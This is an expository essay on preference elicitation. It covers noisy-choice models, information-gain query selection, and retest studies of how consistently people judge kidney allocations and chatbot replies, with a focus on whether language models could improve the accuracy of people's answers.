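# Whether language models can help people answer questions about their preferences more accurately

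## What it means to answer a preference question accurately

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking them questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people which email addresses software should accept. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted user@domain.edu when going through a list of sample addresses.

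The two answers conflict, and it is not obvious which one is wrong. The participant may not have thought of universities when writing the rule, may have clicked "yes" on the .edu address without really looking at it, or may have had no view about .edu addresses until an example appeared. Li and colleagues take the case as a sign that people may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially in technical matters. This participant had written the rule unaided, in a short paragraph, before any software asked a question. Whether a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could have drawn out a better answer depends partly on what "better" means.

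A preference query is a question asked to learn what a person wants or values. It can be a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options the person prefers, or an open-ended question, which the person answers in their own words. Software uses these queries because it cannot act on preferences it has not been given, and what people volunteer is often ambiguous. Someone who tells a news service that they enjoy tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. Software also often needs preferences in a form that people do not naturally supply. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) observe in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that people can easily say they want more holiday, but not that they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. Developers of language models also ask many preference queries. In reinforcement learning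 from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare or rate a model's responses, and training then steers the model towards the kind of response they favoured.

### Four outcomes that come apart

Response accuracy is how closely an answer matches what the person prefers, or the known truth where there is one. Response consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Held-out prediction tests how well the model can predict a person's choices on new cases after seeing that person's answers. Li and colleagues scored it by the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so a forecast of 0.8 for "yes" earned 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Reported effort is how hard people say the task was. Li and colleagues measured it on a scale from 1 to 7, using a question about mental demand worded as in a standard workload questionnaire.

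These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a navigation app asks ten people, "You'd want the fastest route, wouldn't you?" Six of them prefer a slower, quieter road, but all ten say yes because contradicting the question feels awkward. A week later the app asks again and gets the same answers. Response consistency is 100% and nobody found the question hard, but response accuracy is only 40%. A model trained on these answers would predict the next round of replies perfectly but recommend the wrong route to six of the ten people.

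Suppose the app instead asks neutrally, and each person, a little distracted, names the road they prefer 80% of the time. Accuracy doubles, but consistency drops to 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), because two answers agree only when both are right or both are wrong. Someone who judged the two questions by consistency alone would therefore keep the leading one, even though its answers are less accurate.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past queries, then did so again three days later. Across 75 comparisons, they gave the same answer 68.0% of the time. That repeat rate doesn't establish how accurate their answers were. Even if every comparison were equally hard and nobody answered "about the same", an accuracy of either 80% or 20% would produce it. The study also reports a held-out prediction figure of 72.8%, which is how often a model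 predicted which reply people would pick when they had expressed a clear preference. If some of those picks were mistakes, predicting those mistakes still counted as a success.

People can also answer consistently but answer a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators who must pick the more "helpful" response. One reads "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Detecting the mismatch requires interviews about how people understood the word or statistical comparisons between groups, because repeating the question won't reveal it. The same problem arises when language models answer in place of people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) treats self-consistency as necessary for recovering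 a single set of values from a model's answers, but not as sufficient to show that those values belong to the person the model stands in for.

Low effort does not imply accuracy either. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study of decision-support software in which users who had to make explicit trade-offs between attributes reported more effort and thought the system was less accurate. They note that this does not mean the users' decisions were worse.

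### When only the person knows the answer

A teacher can test whether a clearer exam question produces better answers by marking them against a key. Most preference questions have no key outside the mind of the person answering, and that person's reliability is in doubt.

A person's confirmation that an answer reflects their preference is weak evidence that it does. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants read pairs of AI responses, selected the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. Four times per participant, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus, and then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific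 and accurate information". The swaps were easier to miss because the texts were unfamiliar, little was at stake and the page did not show the two responses side by side. Some 40% of participants also showed some form of awareness, for instance by describing the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that many of these participants would have endorsed either response as their own, though not that their original choices were wrong.

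A long line of psychological research suggests that preferences often do not exist before the question is asked, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In the classic evidence that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people choose option A over option B but then score B higher on a numerical scale. They also decide differently about a treatment depending on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

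Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. In one RLHF dataset, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The exchange contained hardly anything to have a preference about. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. That reply might strike a reader as balanced or as evasive, and the score could plausibly have depended on which came to mind first. Sorting answers into the two categories takes judgement, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, and the boundary between them is gradual.

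Robustness is a more workable standard of accuracy for constructed preferences, since no preference existed beforehand for the answer to match. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference holds over time, survives equivalent rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. By this standard, the participant's acceptance of user@domain.edu would count as accurate if the same person also said yes when asked in the abstract whether university addresses should work.

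Researchers who cannot observe accuracy directly use three substitutes. One is to repeat the question, which catches careless answers but misses any error that recurs, such as the one caused by the leading question about routes. Changing the wording or the order of the options between rounds catches more errors.

Researchers also compare answers with later choices. Li and colleagues, for example, had participants judge new cases after five minutes of questioning. Later choices are closer to what a recommendation system has to predict. In most experiments, though, the later choice is just another response on a screen, subject to the same mistakes as the original answer. When the two disagree, the researcher still has to work out which one reflects the person's preference.

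The remaining substitute is to invent a scenario with a known answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which objects and types of terrain add or subtract points, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. In a simple version of such a game, the vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Because the experimenters set the point values, they can check each comparison against them. This measures how well people apply a value scale that someone has given them, which may be easier or harder than consulting their own.

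Even with points, it can be unclear which route is better, because one may have collected more points so far while the other reflects better decisions about where to go next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people toward either standard by showing the relevant number beside each route or by training people to calculate it. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only for some combinations of standard and setting. The points stayed the same throughout, so a new wording can change people's answers without changing what they value, and a changed answer is not necessarily an improvement.

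### The noisy-choice formula

Most mathematical work on preference queries describes the person answering with a noisy-choice model: people usually pick the option they value more, and they err more often when the options are close in value. For a pairwise comparison the standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(choose a) = σ(β(u_a − u_b))

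P(choose a) is the probability that the person picks option a rather than option b. The utilities u_a and u_b are numbers for how much the person values each option. β (beta) is the reliability of the answer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the formula by assuming that the person perceives each utility with some random error and picks whichever option looks better. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like.

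If two options' utilities differ by 1, a person with β = 0 picks the better one 50% of the time. This rises to 62% with β = 0.5, 73% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3. The probability of a mistake approaches zero as β grows. If the options have equal utility, the person picks each with 50% probability whatever β is, and neither choice is a mistake.

Many systems set β to 1 or another constant. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that β should vary with the kind of question, because comparing two routes may be much easier than demonstrating a good one. On this view, β depends on both the person and the question, so changing the question could raise it.

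A rise in β is hard to measure from choices alone, because they depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility. A person with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does a person with β = 2 and a gap of 1. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a clearer question from a stronger preference. The usual solution is to invent a scenario in which the utilities are fixed in advance, so that β is the only unknown. Ghosal and colleagues had people answer on behalf of several known value scales and found the β that best fitted their answers.

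The formula also has no place for the leading question about routes, since it treats every error as random noise around the person's values. One way to make room is to add a term, b, for a push towards option a that has nothing to do with what the person values:

P(choose a) = σ(β(u_a − u_b) + b)

With β = 1 and b = 5, even someone who prefers the quiet road by a full unit of utility says "fastest" 98% of the time. The central question is then whether language models can improve questioning in a way that raises β while keeping b at zero and leaving u_a and u_b unchanged. More consistent answers would not settle this, because a large β and a large b both make answers repeatable. Constructed preferences make the question harder, since the utilities may form during the questioning.

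### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can do four jobs in preference elicitation: find the features that matter, choose the query, word or explain it, and interpret the reply. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system for recommending news articles that divides these jobs between a language model, GPT-4, and a statistical program. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The statistical program then considers pairs of imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features, and selects the pair with the highest expected information gain, meaning the pair for which the reader's answer should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the reader's preferences. GPT-4 turns the two lists of features into a question in ordinary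 language and writes an example article for each option. The reader picks A or B, and the statistical program uses the noisy-choice formula to revise its estimate of how much each feature matters. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 both composed the questions and made the predictions from the transcript.

Interpreting a reply cannot help the person answer more accurately, because they have already answered. It can still improve held-out prediction a good deal. Handa and colleagues gave the same sequences of questions and replies to two predictors, and a statistical program matched readers' choices better than a prompted language model did. The readers' answers were equally accurate in both analyses because they were the same answers. When an experiment reports only better predictions, the improvement may therefore come entirely from better interpretation.

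Finding features can help people answer accurately only by changing the questions they are asked. A model that listed the common endings of email addresses might have shown the participant .edu before the rule was written. Choosing the query affects accuracy more directly, since some comparisons are easier than others. After preliminary tests, Handa and colleagues chose two features per option to balance the reader's mental effort against the information in the answer.

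Wording and explanation are the most direct way to raise β, but also to introduce an unwanted b. A reader who cannot make sense of a list of features may know at once which of two sample headlines they prefer. But if the science headline is lively and the politics one dull, the reader may be choosing the livelier writing rather than the topic. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the choice of query, Handa and colleagues included a group who got the statistical program's comparisons without the translation. These readers saw the raw lists of ones and zeros next to a description of each feature, and had to work out the question themselves.

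## What mathematical models of choice say about easy questions

Software can use the noisy-choice formula to choose questions as well as to interpret answers. If the formula predicts how reliably a person will answer each possible question, the software can compare thousands of questions before asking one. The question it picks depends on what it is programmed to maximise.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table and needs to know how fast its owner wants it to move. At first it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. If it tries only to reduce its uncertainty, it asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the owner cannot tell the two options apart.

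### Volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues attribute such questions to volume removal, a popular rule at the time for choosing what to ask. The software assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate value scales, which are lists of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. An answer lowers the probability of the candidates under which it was unlikely. Volume removal picks the question whose answer should, on average, remove the most probability in this way.

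For a comparison between options a and b, let p be the probability of answer a, averaged over all the candidates. Answer a comes up with probability p and eliminates a share 1 − p. Answer b comes up with probability 1 − p and eliminates a share p. The expected removal is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The score is largest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5. The rule therefore gives a high score to any question whose answer the software cannot predict, whatever the reason. If a and b are the same movement, every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so p = 0.5 and the score is the highest possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options the maximum score is 1 − 1/K, and that K identical options reach it, although the robot can learn nothing from the answer.

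A useful question can earn the same score. If half of the candidates strongly favour a and the other half strongly favour b, the owner would find the choice easy and the answer would eliminate half of the candidates, but p would still be 0.5. Robots using volume removal still learned reasonably well in earlier work. Bıyık and colleagues say this is because the search is difficult, so the software often settles on a question that scores a little below the maximum and happens to be more informative.

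### Expected information gain

Their remedy is to score questions by expected information gain, the criterion that the news recommender OPEN also uses. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 forecast has 0.47 and a certainty has 0. Write H(ω) for the entropy of the software's beliefs about the person's weights, ω, and H(ω | q) for what remains after answer q. The expected information gain is the average fall:

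gain = H(ω) − average of H(ω | q)

In this form the person's difficulty in answering is hard to see, but Bayes' rule brings it out. The rule implies that P(ω | q) / P(ω) = P(q | ω) / P(q). Taking logarithms of both sides and averaging over all weights and answers turns the left side into the gain above and the right side into

gain = H(q) − average of H(q | ω)

H(q) is the questioner's uncertainty about the answer. H(q | ω) is the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the person's values, so it comes entirely from the person's unreliability on that question. Subtracting it removes the high scores that volume removal gives to questions the person would answer at random. With two identical options, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. When half of the candidates firmly favour each option, H(q) is 1 bit and H(q | ω) is close to zero, so the gain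 is close to 1 bit. A question that everyone would answer the same way also scores zero, because the questioner can predict the answer.

The decomposition predates its use for robots. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) interprets the criterion as a search for the question on which the remaining candidates disagree most. *Beyond Labels* (2026) illustrates the second term with labelling a neutral word such as "table". A learner may be quite unsure which label a person will give, but mostly because people label neutral words haphazardly, so asking for more labels would not help.

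Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 randomly generated value scales. Information gain recovered the scales faster and drew fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. The simulated users answered according to the same noisy-choice formula the software used to pick the questions, so the comparison shows how much information gain helps when people behave as the formula assumes. In a smaller user study, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier, which gives some evidence about real people.

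### What a more reliable answer is worth

The decomposition also quantifies the benefit of making a question clearer. Suppose, for example, that half of people value a above b by 1 unit and the other half value b above a by 1 unit. The questioner's uncertainty about the answer is then 1 bit for any β, the reliability of the answer, so changing β changes only the person's uncertainty.

| β | Correct answers | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information per answer (bits) |
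|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by 15 percentage points and almost triples the information in each answer. Assuming mistakes are independent, it takes four answers at β = 1 to learn as much as from one answer at β = 2, because some of the four will usually contradict each other. If a language model could raise β from 1 to 2 by rewording the questions, the person could answer a quarter as many for the same result.

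Only the product of β and the value difference matters, so the questioner could keep the wording and get the same improvement by finding two options that differ by 2 units of value instead of 1.

### When to stop asking

Questions take time, and later answers tend to repeat what earlier ones revealed. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain and derive a rule to stop asking once the best available question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. The penalty can be higher for a confusing question than for a clear one.

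The proof shows that, under the model, a robot should never ask a poor question just to set up better ones later. A series of answers cannot give more information than the sum of what each question would give if the robot asked it immediately. So if even the best question would give too little information to be worth asking now, no series of questions is worth asking either.

In the two-type example, suppose a question is worth asking only if it provides more than 0.3 bits of information. At β = 1, the first question provides 0.16 bits, so it is not worth asking. At β = 2, it provides 0.47 bits and is worth asking, but repeating it would add only about 0.21 bits, so the questioner stops after one answer.

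The stopping rule requires someone to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the owner's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this level by simulating 100 users and finding the information gain at which further questions stopped improving the estimate. They tested it on 100 other simulated users, and questioning ended close to the best point in all four tasks. The proof also assumes that answering one question does not make the person better at answering the next. This assumption would fail for someone who needs a few comparisons to work out what they care about, and the rule could then stop the questions just as the answers became useful.

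### Are hard questions sometimes necessary?

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that obvious decisions reveal little about what a person values. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so that decision doesn't show whether someone puts public health or freedom of movement first. People with these different priorities would disagree about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result.

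The main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. If an observer sees the doctor treat a patient at 90% and send home a patient at 1%, the observer learns only that c is between 0.01 and 0.9. If the doctor instead treats a patient at 22% and sends home a patient at 18%, c must be between 0.18 and 0.22.

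Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after watching

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives 74 decisions if patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it gives 738. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

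At the threshold, treating and not treating are equally good in expectation. According to the noisy-choice formula, people err most often in such close decisions, and Bıyık and colleagues would have a robot avoid asking people to make them.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about mistakes. The doctor in the main theorem makes no random errors, so she always treats at 22% and never at 18%. H(q | ω) is therefore zero for every question she is asked. Expected information gain then reduces to the questioner's uncertainty about the answer, and it favours decisions near the threshold, as Laidlaw and Russell's result does. If the robot's owner could always tell 4.9 from 5.1 m/s, a choice between those speeds would be an excellent first question. Laidlaw and Russell also study an observer who cannot choose the cases, whereas a robot that asks questions can design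 the options it offers.

That freedom removes much of the conflict. For example, suppose the owner's dissatisfaction with a speed equals its distance in m/s from their ideal, and β = 1. The robot can offer 4.9 against 5.1, or 2.5 against 7.5. Both comparisons separate owners whose ideal is below 5 from those whose ideal is above it, so an answer to either would give exactly 1 bit of information if people made no mistakes. In the first comparison, the options differ by at most 0.2 units of value, so the owner chooses the one they prefer at most 55% of the time, and an answer gives about 0.007 bits. In the second, the options differ by up to 5 units, and an answer gives about 0.74 bits.

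Easy questions are enough to locate a person's values roughly, but fine distinctions require choices near indifference, where clearer wording would have the most room to help. For example, an owner whose ideal speed is 4.9 m/s and one whose ideal is 5.1 m/s are both almost indifferent between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s, and no other pair of speeds separates them better. If mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, the robot would need about 270 answers to identify the owner correctly 95% of the time.

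### Asking only about differences that matter

A robot may not need to learn whether its owner's ideal speed is 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, since the owner would be happy with either. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses this idea to choose questions. Different weights on the owner's preferences often lead a robot to the same behaviour, so learning the exact weights can waste questions. The software instead looks for two plausible sets of weights where mistaking one for the other would most worsen the robot's path. It works out the best path for each set and asks the owner to choose between the two paths.

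Such paths differ a lot in value by construction, so the choice between them should be easy. Wilde and colleagues tested this on simulated users who answered by the noisy-choice formula, and compared the regret rule with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues. In a driving task with four features, the simulated users picked the path that suited them better with an average probability of 0.94 under the regret rule and 0.84 under information gain. With more features, the probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92. In a third task, where a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 marked areas, the probability was 0.99 under both methods.

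Easier questions did not produce more accurate estimates of the weights. In the four-feature driving task, choosing questions by information gain gave more accurate weights after ten questions than the regret rule did, but the cars drove equally well by the users' standards. In the two larger tasks, the regret rule produced better behaviour, although neither method recovered the weights well. The quality of the robot's behaviour in one driving situation had a correlation of 0.92 with its quality in new situations, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy of the weights. Held-out prediction can therefore be good even when the estimate of a person's values is poor.

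Wilde and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users, not people. In the simulation, a question was easy whenever the two paths differed enough in value, however many features the user had to weigh. In the four-feature task, questions became harder over the ten rounds under both rules, as the remaining candidates grew more alike. This fits the resolution above, in which broad questions come first and near-ties come later.

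### When the values themselves vary

The simulated users in both robot studies had fixed values and made mistakes only in applying them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, doubted that this is true of people answering moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated people who judged each case by a weighted sum of its features, asked them to compare up to 50 pairs of cases, and checked how often the learned weights predicted their choices on 1,000 new pairs. One version of the software chose questions by expected information gain, another chose the pair that was hardest to classify, and a third chose at random.

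Keswani and colleagues compared two kinds of inconsistency. With response noise, the person works out how much they value each option, and then a random error affects their answer. With preference noise, the person's weights vary slightly at random from question to question, so the number of dependants a patient has may count for more in one comparison than in the next. Under response noise, choosing questions by information gain still outperformed choosing them at random, even when the noise was large. At one fairly high noise level, it did so within 20 comparisons. Under preference noise, it did about as well as random questioning at almost every level tested.

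The mathematics suggests why. Under response noise, the questioner can make the error matter less by choosing options that differ more in value. Under preference noise, the weights a person gives to features vary, so larger differences in features increase the error along with the difference in value. For example, doubling every difference between two patients also doubles the error, so the answer is exactly as reliable as before.

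The two results may differ partly because the amount of noise differed. If the simulation drew the features evenly from their range of 1 to 10, the same noise setting disturbed the comparison about four times as much under preference noise as under response noise. Keswani and colleagues also note that active questioning still helps when preference noise is small.

The simulations also included people who changed their minds partway through. With five features, choosing questions by information gain usually overtook random questioning again within about 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, it often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because each new question was chosen using answers that no longer applied.

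These results matter most for constructed preferences, since a person who forms a new view for each comparison fits the preference-noise model better than the response-noise model. Choosing the options more carefully may therefore do little to help that person answer accurately. Wording that brought the same considerations to mind each time might make their answers more consistent, but it would also influence which preferences they formed.

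### What the formula leaves out

In the noisy-choice formula, options that differ more in value are always easier to compare. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose that answers also become unreliable when the options are too dissimilar, because people lack common ground for comparing them. In their model, the error grows with each option's distance from the person's ideal. For example, with an illustrative noise parameter of 0.5, an owner whose ideal speed is 4 m/s would choose the speed closer to that ideal 63% of the time between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, 88% between 4 and 6, and 73% between 0 and 10. Under the usual formula, with value falling as the square of the distance, the last choice would be the easiest. Nadagouda and colleagues base the change on how people typically respond, but they test the method on synthetic data, text summaries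 and a simulated robot, so the best spacing for real people has yet to be measured.

Neither version has a term for wording. If two questions offer the same options in different words, the value difference is the same, and so are the predicted answers unless someone supplies a new β. That is difficult to do in advance. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which describes a system for personalising vibrations, computes information gain with a fixed noise level because the user's confidence in the next answer is unknown when the software picks the question.

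A leading question shows how large the resulting errors can be. With β = 1 and a push of b = 5 towards option a, as in the question about the fastest route, the first type of person answers a 99.8% of the time and the second type 98.2%. An answer provides about 0.005 bits of information, but software that assumes b = 0 calculates that it will provide 0.16. When the answer is a, the software raises the probability that the person prefers a from 50% to 73%, although the answer justifies only 50.4%. Asking again increases the error, because almost everyone repeats the same answer and the software counts each repetition as new evidence.

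*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does include the explanation that accompanies a question in its formula. It replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature on each question. The robot works out which features its owner neglected while demonstrating a task, such as how close a mug of coffee passes to a person. It then shows the owner two movements, says it is uncertain about that distance, and asks the owner to focus on it. The software keeps β positive for that feature and sets it to zero for all the others, as if the owner ignored them. In a user study, such explanations significantly improved the robot's estimates of what people valued.

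Merker and colleagues build the zeros into the formula in advance, as an assumption about how people respond to the explanation. If an owner reads the explanation but still picks a movement because it keeps the mug away from a laptop, the software attributes the choice to the distance from the person and infers the wrong preference.

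## Studies that ask people the same question twice

How much a language model could improve people's answers depends on how inconsistent those answers are without one. Researchers can measure that inconsistency by asking people the same question twice, as long as people don't repeat their first answer from memory.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependants, years of life gained from the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. The study had five sessions roughly two days apart, each with 60 comparisons and lasting about 22 minutes. The results cover the 404 people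 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

Six comparisons came up twice in every session, so each participant saw each one six to ten times. The software shuffled the features and the positions of the patients each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

The six comparisons differed in how much the features conflicted. In the two easy comparisons, nearly every feature favoured the same patient. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on the other seven features. In the two intermediate comparisons, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In one of these, the first patient had no convictions and didn't drink, while the second had two convictions and one drink a day, but also had three dependants and a healthier weight. In the two hardest comparisons, all eight features differed, with four favouring each patient.

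For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues identified which patient each participant chose more often and calculated the share of that participant's answers that matched. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often in the easy ones.

This measure makes people look more consistent than they are, because chance alone produces a "usual" choice. Someone who tossed a coin six times would match their own more common result 66% of the time on average, not 50%. The sample probably overstates consistency too, because the analysis left out those of the 1,410 participants who failed attention checks and the larger number who didn't complete three sessions.

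### What goes with changing an answer

To measure how difficult a comparison was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues used that person's answers to the other comparisons, the ones that never repeated. They fitted the noisy-choice formula to these answers, which gave a weight w for each feature, and then computed

difficulty = −|Σ w_F (A_F − B_F)|

where A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F. The sum is the gap between the patients' overall scores. A difficulty of zero means a tie, and more negative numbers mean a clearer choice.

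They used entropy to measure how many features a person weighed, calculating it from the importance of each feature in that person's decisions. The entropy is 0 for someone who considers only dependants, 0.69 for someone who relies equally on two features and 2.08 for someone who relies equally on all eight.

A regression related both measures and reaction time to the share of answers that matched the usual choice. The share fell by 4.3 percentage points for each unit the gap between the patients narrowed. It fell by 11.7 points for each unit increase in entropy, or about 8 points each time the number of equally weighted features doubled. Slower answers were also less stable, with a difference of about 8 points between a participant's fastest and slowest times, though this estimate was less certain than the others.

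The difficulty result needs some care because choices alone can't separate reliability from strength of preference. A careless participant gets small weights, which make every comparison look close for that person. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in an earlier, smaller kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Answers were still more stable when the gap between the patients was larger, with a correlation of 0.43 in the comparisons on which people disagreed.

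Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments, with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed responses from 19 people in one and 52 in the other. In the larger experiment, participants stuck to their usual choice more than 99% of the time in three uncontroversial comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time in all six comparisons.

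The experiment also helps distinguish the effect of a close decision from that of a complicated one. In one uncontroversial comparison, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the three controversial ones, but most of the differences favored the same patient, and participants were 99% stable. A language model that only shortened the list of features might therefore do little to make people's answers more consistent, although six comparisons are too few to be sure.

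Rushing and misclicks don't explain much of the instability either. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than answers in general (92% against 93%). In the controversial comparisons, participants typically spent about eight seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and six on the rest. After each choice, a window showed which patient would get the kidney and let participants go back. They did so less than 2% of the time, so asking people whether they are sure would have caught few of the reversals.

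### Judging the same AI replies again

Retests of this kind are rare for the judgements that developers use to train language models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest in which ten people, unable to see their earlier choices, preferred the same chatbot reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called a reply "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

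This sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range is actually wider because the same ten people supplied them all. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six, though it is in the direction that the noisy-choice formula predicts and the kidney studies found. The replies were also easier to tell apart than usual, because the researchers had chosen the 15 pairs that differed most in substance from each person's 100 candidates.

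The 68% can't be set directly beside the kidney figures, because it counts how often two answers agree, not how often an answer matches the person's usual one. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

For people who do better than guessing, this can be turned round to give

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to p = 0.8. The table shows both sets of results on both scales, with the converted figures in italics. The conversions are rough because they assume that everyone is equally reliable and that a person's usual answer is the correct one.

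| Judgement | Answers matching the usual or correct one | Pairs of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, most stable comparison | 94% | *89%* |
| Kidney patients, least stable comparison | 80% | *68%* |
| AI replies, "much better" | *85%* | 74% |
| AI replies, "slightly better" | *71%* | 59% |
| AI replies, all | *80%* | 68% |

On a common scale, people judged chatbot replies about as consistently as they judged the hardest kidney comparison.

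The formula also implies that a model can match people's answers more often than people repeat them. A model that knew exactly what each person preferred would disagree with them only when they made a mistake, so with p = 0.85 it would match 85% of their answers. A person's two answers agree less often than that because either can be wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them, but this comparison understates how much the model could improve.

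An improvement in the question would also be hard to detect with a retest this small. If new wording raised p from 0.80 to 0.85, agreement would rise from 68% to 74.5%. An experimenter would need about 750 repeated comparisons for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

### When agreement misleads

The conversion from 68% to 0.8 depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real answers. For example, agreement would also be 68% if people always reported their preferences correctly but 32% of those preferences changed within the three days.

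Memory shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. If people are right only 70% of the time but remember and repeat a quarter of their earlier answers, agreement is just over 68%. A stable bias, like the one from the leading question about the fastest route, shifts the estimate further in the same direction.

The formula also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. A person might instead have a firm view in 36% of them and guess in the rest. They would give the same answer twice in all of the first group and half of the second, so agreement would be 36% + 32% = 68%, but they would also be right only 68% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody does worse than guessing, an agreement of 68% is compatible with any average accuracy from 68% to 80%, so the figure of 0.8 is the highest possible.

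The retest counted a comparison as consistent only if the person preferred the same reply both times, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If people gave ties at that rate in the retest, regardless of which reply they preferred, then the answers that named a winner agreed 83% of the time, which would put p at about 0.91.

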